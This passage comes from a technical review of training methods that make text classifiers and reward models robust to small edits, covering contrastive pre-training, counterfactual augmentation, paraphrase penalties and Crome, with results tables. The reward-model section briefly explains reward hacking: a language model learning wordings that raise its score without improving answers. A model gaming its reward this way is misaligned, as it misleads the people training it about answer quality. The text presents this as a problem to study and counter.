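1. A tagging program finds the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.
2. For the synonym version, CLINE replaces words with synonyms, more general words or other forms of the same word, changing about 40% of the text.
3. For the antonym version, it replaces words with antonyms or random words, changing about 20%.

The synonym version therefore has about twice as many changed words, but the training treats it as the closer one. This counters the tendency of representations to move farther when more words change. The random words are a weakness because they can produce nonsense instead of an opposite meaning, and Wang and colleagues don't state how many of the replacements are random. The more general words can also change the correct label in some tasks. For example, "A dog is running in a park" entails "A dog is outside", but "An animal is running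 in a park" does not.

The network trains on three losses at once, with weights that it learns during training.

- The **masked-word loss** is RoBERTa's original objective of filling in hidden words.
- The **replaced-word loss** trains the network to mark which words in each edited version are replacements.
- The **contrastive loss** compares the vector of the original text with those of the two edited versions.

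If $s_{\text{syn}}$ and $s_{\text{ant}}$ are the dot products of the original's vector with those of the synonym and antonym versions, the contrastive loss for one text is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{\text{syn}}}}{e^{s_{\text{syn}}} + e^{s_{\text{ant}}}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s_{\text{ant}} - s_{\text{syn}}}\right).$$

The form on the right shows that the loss depends only on the difference between the two similarities, as in a triplet loss. If the antonym version is wrongly more similar by 1, the loss is 1.31. If the synonym version is more similar by 1, the loss is 0.31. The loss keeps falling as this second gap widens but never reaches zero, so there is no margin to choose.

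Contrastive methods often compare a text with many unrelated ones. CLINE uses a single "hard negative", the antonym version, because Wang and colleagues wanted the network to learn small changes in meaning rather than differences between arbitrary sentences. The replaced-word loss also trains the network to detect changes to individual words, including the synonyms that the contrastive loss trains it to treat as unimportant.

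Training took 30,000 steps of 256 texts each on 32 GPUs. This is far more computation than BAT needs for one task, but the same model can be used for any number of tasks.

### CLINE on human-written edits

Wang and colleagues tested CLINE on four contrast sets. In PERSPECTRUM, the model must decide whether an argument supports or opposes a claim. Each table cell gives RoBERTa's result followed by CLINE's. The last column is an estimate, calculated from the other columns, of how often a model failed on the edits after getting the original right.

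| Dataset | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edited texts | Consistency | Failures after a correct original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 93.6 → 94.5% | 93.0 → 93.9% | 87.1 → 88.5% | 6.9 → 6.3% |
| PERSPECTRUM | 80.6 → 81.6% | 78.8 → 80.2% | 65.0 → 72.2% | 19 → 12% |
| BoolQ | 69.6 → 73.9% | 60.6 → 63.9% | 43.9 → 47.8% | 37 → 35% |
| SNLI | 90.8 → 91.3% | 75.2 → 76.0% | 67.8 → 69.2% | 25 → 24% |

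CLINE did better on every measure, but much of its gain in consistency on IMDb, BoolQ and SNLI comes from classifying more of the original texts correctly. PERSPECTRUM is the only dataset where it became much better at handling edits to texts it had classified correctly.

These gains look small beside BAT's, which lowered the antonym attack's success rate by more than 20 points. But people wrote the edits in the contrast sets, so the test doesn't depend on the WordNet antonyms that CLINE saw in training. No comparable result exists for BAT. Wang and colleagues chose the learning rates on the contrast sets, which inflates the numbers for both models but probably affects the comparison between them less.

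### Which part of CLINE helps

To test the hard negatives, Wang and colleagues trained a variant with randomly chosen texts in place of the antonym versions. They also trained one without the replaced-word loss. The table gives the consistency of each after fine-tuning on all of the task's training data or only 1% of it.

| Model | PERSPECTRUM, all data | BoolQ, all data | PERSPECTRUM, 1% | BoolQ, 1% |
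|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 65.0% | 43.9% | 13.8% | 27.5% |
| CLINE with random negatives | 65.9% | 44.5% | 14.7% | 30.0% |
| CLINE without replaced-word loss | 68.9% | 46.6% | 29.0% | 32.2% |
| CLINE | 72.2% | 47.8% | 33.6% | 33.7% |

With all the data, random negatives kept only about an eighth of the gain on PERSPECTRUM and less than a sixth on BoolQ. This also shows that the benefit doesn't come simply from 30,000 extra steps of pre-training. Removing the replaced-word loss eliminated nearly half of the gain on PERSPECTRUM, though Wang and colleagues call the effect small. They didn't test that loss without the contrastive one, so it is unclear how much it would help alone.

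It is also unclear how the contrastive loss helps. In the earlier test with synonym and antonym triples, CLINE raised BERT's score from 42.4% to 58.0%, but the version built from RoBERTa, which produced all the results above, scored only 42.1% with the same kind of vector. In most triples, then, the antonym version was still closer to the original than the synonym version was, as measured by cosine similarity. The improvement after fine-tuning must come partly from information that this measure doesn't capture.

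### What CLINE's tests leave open

The evidence that CLINE reduces fickleness is weaker. On texts edited by TextFooler, CLINE was only 0.3 to 0.8 points more accurate than RoBERTa across all four datasets. Fine-tuning RoBERTa with FreeLB helped more on every dataset. CLINE fine-tuned with FreeLB had the highest accuracy, with 95.9% on IMDb and 58.7% on SNLI, compared with 95.2% and 58.1% for RoBERTa with FreeLB.

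All the models were tested on the same fixed set of edited texts. This can make a method look much more robust than it is, as it did with A2T. Nobody has reported a new attack on CLINE.

More surprisingly, Wang and colleagues report results for CLINE with FreeLB on TextFooler's edits but not on the contrast sets, even though their pilot experiment found that FreeLB makes BERT and RoBERTa worse on contrast sets. Those results would have shown whether CLINE's pre-training prevents this damage. Without them, no single CLINE model has been shown to achieve both a large gain against fickleness and a gain against obstinacy.

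### Later evidence on the choice of negatives

Later work supports the finding that negatives need to be close to the original. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) trains a sentence encoder to separate answers by their factual content. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the untrained encoder scored 0.679. Training that only pulled matching answers together lowered the score to 0.650. Adding answers to other questions as negatives raised it to 0.705, and using wrong answers to the same question raised it to 0.759.

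The drop to 0.650 matters for BAT because Chen and colleagues never tested their loss with only the pull term. In this experiment, pulling alone made the encoder worse at telling different facts apart. The task was not text classification, though, so the result may not carry over.

*Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection* (2026), an earlier paper on the fact-checking method described above, also found hard negatives more useful than claims paired with arbitrary other documents. It paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back, which changes the wording without a synonym list but assumes that the translation preserves the label.

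### Classifiers with negatives from language models

Some later methods replace dictionary antonyms with better edits. *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (2023) searches for groups of words that together determine the label and makes several negatives per text by replacing different groups. *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the closest recent counterpart to BAT, uses GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each training text with small changes that flip its label. This approach works for single texts and needs no antonym list.

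SALAD makes positive examples by hiding words instead of replacing them with synonyms. It first tests which parts of speech matter by deleting, for example, all verbs and measuring how far a normal classifier's accuracy falls. It then hides some words of the types that matter little, such as "the" and "for". A triplet loss pulls this partly hidden copy towards the original and pushes the rewritten text away. Unlike BAT, SALAD also trains on the rewritten text's new label.

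The table gives the accuracy of a large RoBERTa model on human-written edits that change the label. SupCon is a contrastive method that pulls texts with the same label together and pushes texts with different labels apart, without using any edited negatives.

| Training | Sentiment | Sexism detection | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.3% | 49.2% | 69.9% |
| SupCon | 88.1% | 22.6% | 60.0% |
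| SALAD | 95.9% | 88.5% | 80.9% |

SALAD's accuracy on unedited texts stayed within one percentage point of normal training on all three tasks. Training on the rewritten inference texts without the triplet loss or the hidden-word copies gave an average accuracy of 71.4% on original and edited texts, against 84.7% for the full method. That comparison removes both components at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes.

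SupCon's results show that a contrastive loss can increase obstinacy if its negatives are ordinary texts with other labels. Its accuracy on sexism detection was 22.6%, far below chance for two equally common labels, so the classifier apparently kept its old label for most edited sentences.

Bae and colleagues' comparison also adds to the evidence for the tradeoff, though they don't discuss it. They tested three methods that add reworded or slightly damaged copies of training texts with the original labels. These methods lowered accuracy on the edited sexism texts from 49.2% to between 25.6% and 37.7%. The methods also lowered accuracy on inference by 0.3 to 6.4 points, but had mixed effects on sentiment. The sexism test has only about 260 sentences, but its drops are too large to dismiss as noise.

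Bae and colleagues didn't test SALAD against a synonym attack, so we don't know whether it also reduces fickleness. SALAD hides words like "the" and "for", which teaches a classifier to ignore them but doesn't teach it that "main" and "principal" mean the same thing.

Hard negatives can also make a classifier depend too much on the edited words. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, explain this with a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. Let $r$ be the value of the edited features in the original, $r'$ their value after the edit, and $c$ the value of everything else. The difference between the classifier's scores for the two texts is

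$$(w_r r + w_c c) - (w_r r' + w_c c) = w_r (r - r').$$

The unedited features cancel out, so the easiest way to separate the pair is to increase $w_r$ and ignore the context. A classifier that learns too much from swaps of "good" and "bad" may misclassify "This movie is not that good".

PairCFR therefore puts each original text in the same batch as its human-edited versions and uses a contrastive loss that compares the original with both these edits and unrelated texts. This raised BERT's average accuracy on five unfamiliar natural language inference test sets to 55.6%, from 52.7% with ordinary training on the same edits. Very large batches seemed to dilute the effect of the edits. So random negatives are a poor substitute for hard ones, as in CLINE, but can be a useful addition to them.

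Qiu and colleagues also found that leaving neutral examples out of the contrastive loss raised the average from 53.9% to 55.6%. They suggest that neutral pairs are too varied to form one group. This supports treating neutral pairs separately, as Chen and colleagues did in their antonym attack.

### Costs for similarity and search

Pushing small edits apart can make the representation less useful for other tasks. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 negate each of 31,000 sentences in four ways, including with "not", "no" and opposite words. They trained the model to push the negated sentences away from the originals and pull hedged ones closer, such as "I will probably go to school" for "I will go to school". After training, the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39.

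The average score on four negation tests rose from 32.1 to 54.2. On general tests, the encoder's average score rose from 65.1 to 69.7 for classification but fell from 43.1 to 35.8 for search. In a further experiment on fewer general tests, the search score fell from 48.5 to 34.6 with the full method, and to 30.9 with a version that pushed negations away but didn't use hedged sentences. Balancing the edits therefore reduced the damage to search but didn't prevent it. Hedged sentences are also questionable as positives for inference, because "I will probably go" doesn't entail "I will go".

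Fine-tuning can make an encoder worse at finding paraphrases even without hard negatives. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026), fine-tuning with hard negatives made an encoder almost perfect at separating correct definitions from negated ones, but the rate at which it found a paraphrase among its top ten results fell from 70.4% to 65.6%. The rate for a similar encoder trained without hard negatives fell to 65.5%, so the drop seems to come from fine-tuning in general.

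The most carefully controlled recent test is *TypedCSIP* (Liu and Tan, 2026). Its classifier reads a Chinese law and a lower-ranking rule and decides whether they conflict, and if so, in which of four ways. For each conflicting rule, experts wrote a minimal revision that removes the conflict. Like CLINE, TypedCSIP uses edited text in a first stage of training and then fine-tunes the encoder on the task, but its first stage also teaches the model that the revised rule has no conflict.

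Liu and Tan preregistered their analysis and trained each version 18 times. The method raised the average F1 score across the five labels by 0.9 points with a Chinese RoBERTa model and by 1.3 points with a legal one. Many test cases shared both the higher law and the expert revision with a training case, but the gain remained positive on the 244 that did not. When they reused the encoder to search for the relevant higher law, accuracy fell by 20.8 points. A team that wants both a classifier and a search tool would probably need to train separate encoders.

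## Training on edited texts with their new labels

SALAD trains a classifier on the correct label of each edited text and adds a contrastive loss. An older, simpler approach adds edited texts to the training data with their new labels and uses only the ordinary loss. Researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data.

Suppose the positive training review "This horror film has a gripping plot" is edited to "This horror film has a tedious plot". BAT's contrastive loss would push the two reviews' representations apart without teaching the classifier the new label. The ordinary loss trains the classifier to output "negative" for the edited review. This loss is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$ if the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 10%, and about 0.1 if the probability is 90%.

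The pair also trains the classifier to ignore the genre. "Horror" now occurs once with each label, so it doesn't help to predict either. Without the edited review, the classifier might learn to associate "horror" with bad reviews, because most of the horror films in its training data had them.

However, the ordinary loss doesn't control distances. The two reviews can stay close together as long as the classifier's decision boundary runs between them, and a harmless rewording might then move one of them across it. In principle, this training could therefore reduce obstinacy but increase fickleness.

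### Edits written by people

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit about 2,400 IMDb reviews so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised the reviewer's rating from 3 stars to 8.

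For SNLI, workers edited the premise and, separately, the hypothesis to produce each of the two other labels, which gave four edited versions of every pair. Three other workers checked each new label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The final training set had about 1,700 original pairs and 6,700 edited ones. The whole project cost $10,778, and in pilot tests an edit took four or five minutes.

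The table gives BERT's accuracy on original and edited test reviews.

| Training reviews | Original test reviews | Edited test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 edited | 93.2% | 93.9% |

With 3,400 training reviews, replacing half of the originals with edited ones cut BERT's error rate on edited reviews from 13.9% to 4.9%, but raised it by 1.7 points on original reviews. Training on 19,000 original reviews instead reduced errors on edited reviews much less. The effect of adding edited reviews was far larger for a recurrent network without BERT's pre-training. It classified 55.7% of edited reviews correctly after training on the 1,700 originals, little better than guessing, and 92.0%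 after training on both original and edited reviews.

The edits brought a large gain on SNLI, but accuracy on original examples also fell more there. Replacing 8,300 original training pairs with a mixed set of the same size raised BERT's accuracy from 44.6% to 64.6% on pairs with an edited premise and from 66.1% to 69.6% on pairs with an edited hypothesis, but lowered it from 77.8% to 73.5% on original pairs.

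Edited premises are difficult because SNLI's hypotheses often reveal the label. A network given only the hypotheses labelled 69% of the original test pairs correctly. In the edited data, the same hypothesis occurs with all three labels, depending on the premise, so the hypothesis alone no longer predicts the label.

Part of these gains may come from the classifiers learning the workers' style, since the test edits followed the same instructions as the training edits. BERT could tell edited reviews from original ones 77% of the time. But Kaushik and colleagues also found gains on unedited texts. Training on the mixed set instead of the same number of original reviews raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

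### Questions made unanswerable

Welbl and colleagues avoided the cost of human editing. Swapping a name in a question usually makes it unanswerable from the passage, so they could give every edited question the label "no answer" automatically. If $\Omega$ is the normal training data and $\Omega'$ the edited questions, training minimises

$$L(\Omega) + \lambda\, L(\Omega'),$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the edited questions. They tried two ways of choosing $\Omega'$. Data augmentation swaps names at random, while adversarial training searches for swaps that currently make the model fail. Both methods keep replacing the edited questions as the model changes.

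The table gives results for BERT on SQuAD 2.0. The attack success rates are for name swaps, with a search that tries up to 32 or 256 replacements per step. F1 measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Training | Attack success, 32 replacements | Attack success, 256 replacements | F1, answerable questions | Accuracy, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 44.0% | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0% |
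| Data augmentation | 4.5% | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7% |
| Adversarial training | 11.0% | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1% |

Random swaps therefore protected the model better than swaps chosen by an attack. Welbl and colleagues suspect that adversarial training overfits to the attack.

Overall F1 barely changed with either method, but data augmentation led to fewer errors on unanswerable questions and more on answerable ones. Attacks may therefore have succeeded less often partly because the model output "no answer" more often. This can't be the whole explanation, because on NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, data augmentation cut the attack success rate from 37.3% to 20.8% while F1 on answerable questions rose slightly.

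The protection also carried over to names that had not appeared in the training edits. When the attack used the same type of edit with these new names, it succeeded on 51.7% of questions after normal training, 20.7% after data augmentation and 23.8% after adversarial training.

Welbl and colleagues then tested whether the edits discourage a common shortcut. They trained a smaller BERT on passages that contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number for a "how many" question, so a model could answer without reading the rest of the question. The test passages contained several candidates. Data augmentation raised F1 from 63.1 to 66.6 for questions about people, from 58.2 to 65.6 for dates and from 48.0 to 58.9 for numbers. Normal training without the mismatch between training and test passages reached 78.1, 81.7 and 80.5, so augmentation recovered about a quarter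 to a third of the F1 lost to the mismatch.

### Learning the edits instead of the meaning

The main objection is that a classifier may learn only the changes that editors make. In the review of the horror film, "horror" stopped predicting the label because it stayed in the text when the label changed. Any other meaningful word that the editor leaves alone also stops predicting the label.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analyse this kind of training with a linear classifier. Each text has meaningful features, whose relation to the label never changes, and accidental features, whose relation to it may differ in new data. The classifier learns to give zero weight to the features that the edits leave unchanged, which are the accidental ones and any meaningful ones that the edits don't reverse.

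Partial editing can therefore be worse than no editing. Let $a$ be the share of the meaningful signal that lies in the edited features. Joshi and He put the break-even point at $a \approx 0.77$ when meaningful and accidental features are equally strong. But their assumptions seem to give an error of $\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$ with partial edits and $\frac{1}{6}$ without edits, so the break-even point should be $a = \frac{1}{2}$. With either value, edits do harm if they miss too much of what determines the label.

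They tested this on the edited SNLI pairs by sorting the edits into types and training RoBERTa on one type at a time. Every training set had 1,400 examples. The table gives accuracy on each type of edit.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
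| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions by 4 points but reduced it on changed negations by 14, so reducing obstinacy for one type of edit can increase it for another. The pattern was weaker on BoolQ, the dataset of yes/no questions, where training on word replacements also raised accuracy on changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8% and on insertions from 57.1% to 66.8%.

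In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa separately on 1,700 original SNLI pairs, on those originals plus all of their edited versions (8,300 pairs in total), and on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. On MNLI, the model trained with the edited pairs did better than the one trained on the originals alone, but no better than the one trained on ordinary pairs.

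One likely reason is that edited pairs repeat most of their wording. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Because writing an edit takes roughly as long as writing a new example, Huang and colleagues saw no obvious value in paying crowd workers for edits as training data.

Joshi and He found that the comparison also depends on the amount of data and the model. Training on edited SNLI pairs gave higher accuracy on MNLI than training on unedited pairs only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. With the full edited set, BERT scored 60.2%, compared with 59.7% for unedited data, but RoBERTa scored 70.0%, compared with 73.8% for unedited data. RoBERTa may already have learned much of what it could gain from the edits during its more extensive pre-training.

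These MNLI results don't contradict Kaushik and colleagues' results on edited pairs, because a training set can improve a classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar texts without helping it detect when a small edit changes the label, or the reverse. The experiment with separate edit types is stronger evidence against this kind of training, because it tests label-changing edits directly.

### More varied edits and paired training

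If narrow edits are the problem, more varied ones should help. Joshi and He tested this by adding edit types one at a time while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples, and accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of types.

Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern with T5, another pre-trained language model. Its average accuracy on five unfamiliar inference tests rose from 58.6% with one edited version per original to 64.5% with four, compared with 61.2% after training on 20,000 unedited pairs. However, the edited training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples, so variety wasn't the only difference.

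Another way to get variety is to allow edits that are not minimal. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated rewrites of film reviews with larger and more natural changes. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification on familiar and unfamiliar data, and in some settings it worked better than training on human edits.

Qiu and colleagues' PairCFR changes the training instead of the edits. It minimises a weighted sum of the contrastive loss described earlier and the ordinary loss, $\lambda L_{\text{contrastive}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{ordinary}}$.

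RoBERTa averaged 64.7% accuracy on the five inference tests with unedited data, 63.8% with human edits and the ordinary loss, and 66.8% with PairCFR. A contrastive method that used machine-translated copies instead of label-changing edits reached 65.9%, so less than a percentage point of PairCFR's gain clearly depends on the edits. The edits mattered more for BERT, which averaged 55.6% with PairCFR and 52.4% with the translated copies.

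### Edits written by language models

Language models can easily produce varied edits, but not all of these edits change the correct label. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits with those of ChatGPT and two smaller models as training data for detecting sexism and hate speech. They assumed that every generated edit had flipped the label. On unfamiliar datasets, human edits worked best for hate speech, closely followed by ChatGPT's, while a mixture of human and generated edits worked best for sexism. The smaller models' edits did worse, probably because many of them changed too little to flip the label.

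*Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) addresses this by training a second classifier to compare the original with the edited text and predict whether the label has changed. The method needs some human labels, but far fewer than checking every edit would.

Many researchers instead ask another language model to judge the new label. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 such judges with 90 native English speakers. The speakers judged that 42% to 73% of the sentiment edits had changed the label, depending on the model and method that produced them. The judge models usually gave higher figures. Even the best judge models differed from people by an average of 23 percentage points across the study's tasks, and the researchers concluded that generating training data fully automatically was not good enough.

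For SNLI, people found that every sampled edit had changed the label. That rate is surprisingly high, given that Kaushik and colleagues had to discard some of their human-written pairs. The judges counted far fewer changes, and they may sometimes have been right.

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, had a language model revise each edit until a classifier's prediction flipped to the intended label. When they trained on edits from a 7-billion-parameter model, the results varied greatly between tasks. The table gives accuracy on human-written edits that change the label. The ranges cover six kinds of feedback the model received between revisions.

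| Training data | IMDb | SNLI, edited premise | SNLI, edited hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 50.1% | 33.4% | 33.9% |
| With human edits | 91.3% | 50.9% | 57.0% |
| With iFlip's edits | 71.1–90.9% | 27.0–33.0% | 33.8–36.9% |

On IMDb, the best generated edits were nearly as useful as human ones. On SNLI, they barely helped for edited hypotheses and hurt for edited premises. However, the classifiers trained only on original texts were very weak, doing no better than guessing on the edited texts, so the large gain on IMDb may not carry over to a well-trained classifier.

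iFlip's stopping rule is also poorly suited to curing obstinacy, because it relies on the classifier's prediction instead of the correct label. If the classifier wrongly keeps its old label after a good edit, iFlip rejects the edit and asks for further changes. It therefore removes exactly the small edits from which an obstinate classifier could learn the most. If the classifier is fickle, iFlip can accept a harmless rewording and attach the wrong label to it.

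Better editing models may avoid some of these problems. SALAD, which used GPT-4o-mini to edit texts, improved RoBERTa's accuracy on human-edited inference pairs by 11 points, although its contrastive loss and partly masked copies of the texts also contributed.

### The effect on fickleness

Nobody appears to have run both a synonym attack and an antonym attack on classifiers trained with label-flipping edits alone. But some of the inference tests that Qiu and colleagues used measure fickleness indirectly, because they contain MNLI pairs with changes that should not affect the label. One test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, another adds "and true is true", and a third introduces spelling errors.

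| Training of RoBERTa | Unedited MNLI | "and false is not true" | "and true is true" | Spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SNLI | 70.4% | 52.5% | 61.8% | 67.4% |
| Human edits, ordinary loss | 70.4% | 45.8% | 64.8% | 67.4% |
| Human edits, PairCFR | 71.8% | 55.2% | 65.9% | 68.9% |

Training on edits with the ordinary loss made RoBERTa more fickle when the added phrase contained "not" and less fickle when it didn't. It made no difference on spelling errors. The results vary a lot between runs, but BERT also became more fickle with "not", as did Joshi and He's classifiers and those of Huang and colleagues.

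This happened because crowd workers often created a contradiction by adding a negation, which made "not" an even stronger sign of contradiction than it already was in SNLI. The classifier then reacted to the word even where it changed nothing. PairCFR avoided this damage for RoBERTa, but only partly for BERT.

Detectors of abusive language can have a similar problem. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT on posts that mention gender or other identities. Training on label-flipping edits reduced the share of sexist posts it missed from 64% to 33%, but raised the share of harmless posts it flagged from 16% to 37%. For hate speech, misses fell from 44% to 24% and false alarms rose from 36% to 43%. Both kinds of error fell on a separate set of hand-designed hate speech tests. These tests measure an excessive reaction to certain words,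 not fickleness itself, because they don't compare a post with a reworded version.

Welbl and colleagues measured both failures, but with a different kind of harmless edit. They tested their data augmentation on Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, which are added to passages without changing the correct answer. F1 rose from 66.0 to 70.3 on one set of these passages and from 74.9 to 76.5 on another. The same kind of training reduced both obstinacy under name swaps and fickleness under distracting sentences. They didn't test paraphrased questions, where a model that has become more likely to output "no answer" might do worse.

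A more direct safeguard is to train on both kinds of edit, each with its correct label. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) does this for classifiers that judge whether evidence supports a claim. It keeps the old label after adding a distracting sentence to the evidence, and changes the label to "not enough information" or "not supporting" after removing necessary information. For duplicate questions, the equivalent would be to train on the "principal difference" version from the opening example, labelled "duplicate", and the "main similarity" version, labelled "not duplicate".

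## Reward models and classifiers built on large language models

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and a language model's answer and outputs a score, which should be higher for better answers. Developers usually build one by training a language model on people's judgements of answers. They then use the reward model's scores to train another language model, or to pick the best of several answers.

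Fickleness and obstinacy matter especially in reward models because training pushes the language model towards whatever raises the reward model's score, much as an automatic attack does. If a certain wording raises the score without improving the answer, the language model learns to use it. Researchers call this reward hacking. If a factual error doesn't lower the score, training doesn't discourage it.

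The earlier definitions need a small change because a reward model outputs scores instead of labels. Tests usually present two answers to the same question and check whether the better one scores higher. A reward model is fickle if a harmless rewording changes which answer scores higher, and obstinate if it doesn't lower an answer's score after an edit makes the answer worse.

### Training on paraphrases

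In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models for fickleness. They started from RewardBench, a standard set of questions that each have a better and a worse answer, and applied 28 changes that should not affect which answer is better. Some were paraphrases or typos, and others were artificial, such as spaces around every punctuation mark. They usually made the same change to both answers, so that any harm to the style would affect both equally.

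All ten models became less accurate, and some fell below the 50% expected from guessing. One cause was the formatting of RewardBench's maths problems, where the correct solution always has its final result in a box and the wrong one always has it under the heading "Answer". Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%.

To reduce fickleness, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on answers $y$ with human scores $s$ and a machine-written paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ of each answer. If $r(x,y)$ is the model's score for answer $y$ to question $x$, training minimises the average of

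$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. The paper uses $\alpha = 10$, so a gap of one point between paraphrases adds ten times as much to the total loss as an error of one point in the score. This is one-sided training, and only the first term discourages the model from giving every answer the same score.

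The table gives the share of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Part of RewardBench | Original texts, normal training | Original texts, with penalty | Changed texts, normal training | Changed texts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

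The accuracy gap between original and changed texts shrank in every part. For Chat Hard it roughly halved, from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original texts. On Safety, the gap shrank only because accuracy fell more on the original texts than on the changed ones. Wu and colleagues think accuracy fell there because their training data contained no safety examples.

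The penalty reduced the damage from many changes that the model was never trained on. But the loss of accuracy from paraphrases, which the model was trained on, hardly changed on Chat Hard (from 6.6 to 6.4 points) and rose slightly on Reasoning (from 4.9 to 5.5).

Wu and colleagues did not test whether the model still responds to changes of meaning, which they describe as a complementary question. The closest evidence is its accuracy on the original texts. The model got 4.2 points worse at ranking the pairs in Chat Hard, which differ subtly, as we would expect if the penalty had made it less sensitive to small but important differences. However, Wu and colleagues suspect that high scores on the original RewardBench partly reflect overfitting, so some of the lost accuracy may not have mattered much.

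The trained model was still useful. A language model judge preferred its results to those from a normally trained reward model in up to 59% of cases when the models were used to pick the best of 64 answers or to help train a language model. This general preference doesn't show whether the trained model lets more factual errors through.

### Crome: training on quality and irrelevance

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on both kinds of signal, using a method called Crome.

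1. A language model lists the attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer so that one attribute becomes better or worse and the rest changes as little as possible. The better version gets the label "preferred".
3. Crome takes pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, and attaches each pair to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so the pair gets the label "tie".
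4. It keeps only the new pairs that a normally trained reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and adds them to the original training data.

The pairs from the second step are label-changing edits with their new labels, as in counterfactually augmented data. The tie pairs are more unusual because they are not paraphrases. They address a side effect of the second step: the clearer or more accurate version is often longer too, so a reward model could learn to prefer length. Under an unrelated question, the longer version should score no higher, so the model can't simply add points for length. In principle, it could still add them only when an answer fits the question, and neither kind of pair would necessarily correct that.

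Let $\Delta$ be the score of the first answer minus the score of the second, and let $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ be the probability that the model gives to the first answer being better. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{\text{preferred}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The printed formula has the wrong sign in front of the second sum, which would reward the model for scoring tied answers differently. With the sign corrected, equal scores give a loss of 0.69, whether one answer is preferred or the two are tied. If the first answer scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13 if that answer is preferred but rises to 1.13 if the two are tied. Srivastava and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$.

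The table gives results for a reward model built on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open Google model. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs to the training data but doesn't edit individual attributes.

| Training | RewardBench average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 60.0% |
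| RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 72.7% |

The paper's abstract gives Crome's gains over RRM as up to 5.4 points on average and 13.2 on safety, but in the table, which shows averages over three training runs, the gains are 5.3 and 12.4 points. Crome's average was also 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's with two smaller base models and with a second type of reward model. But Crome did worse than RRM on Chat Hard in three of the six comparisons, so it doesn't reliably improve the ranking of subtly different answers.

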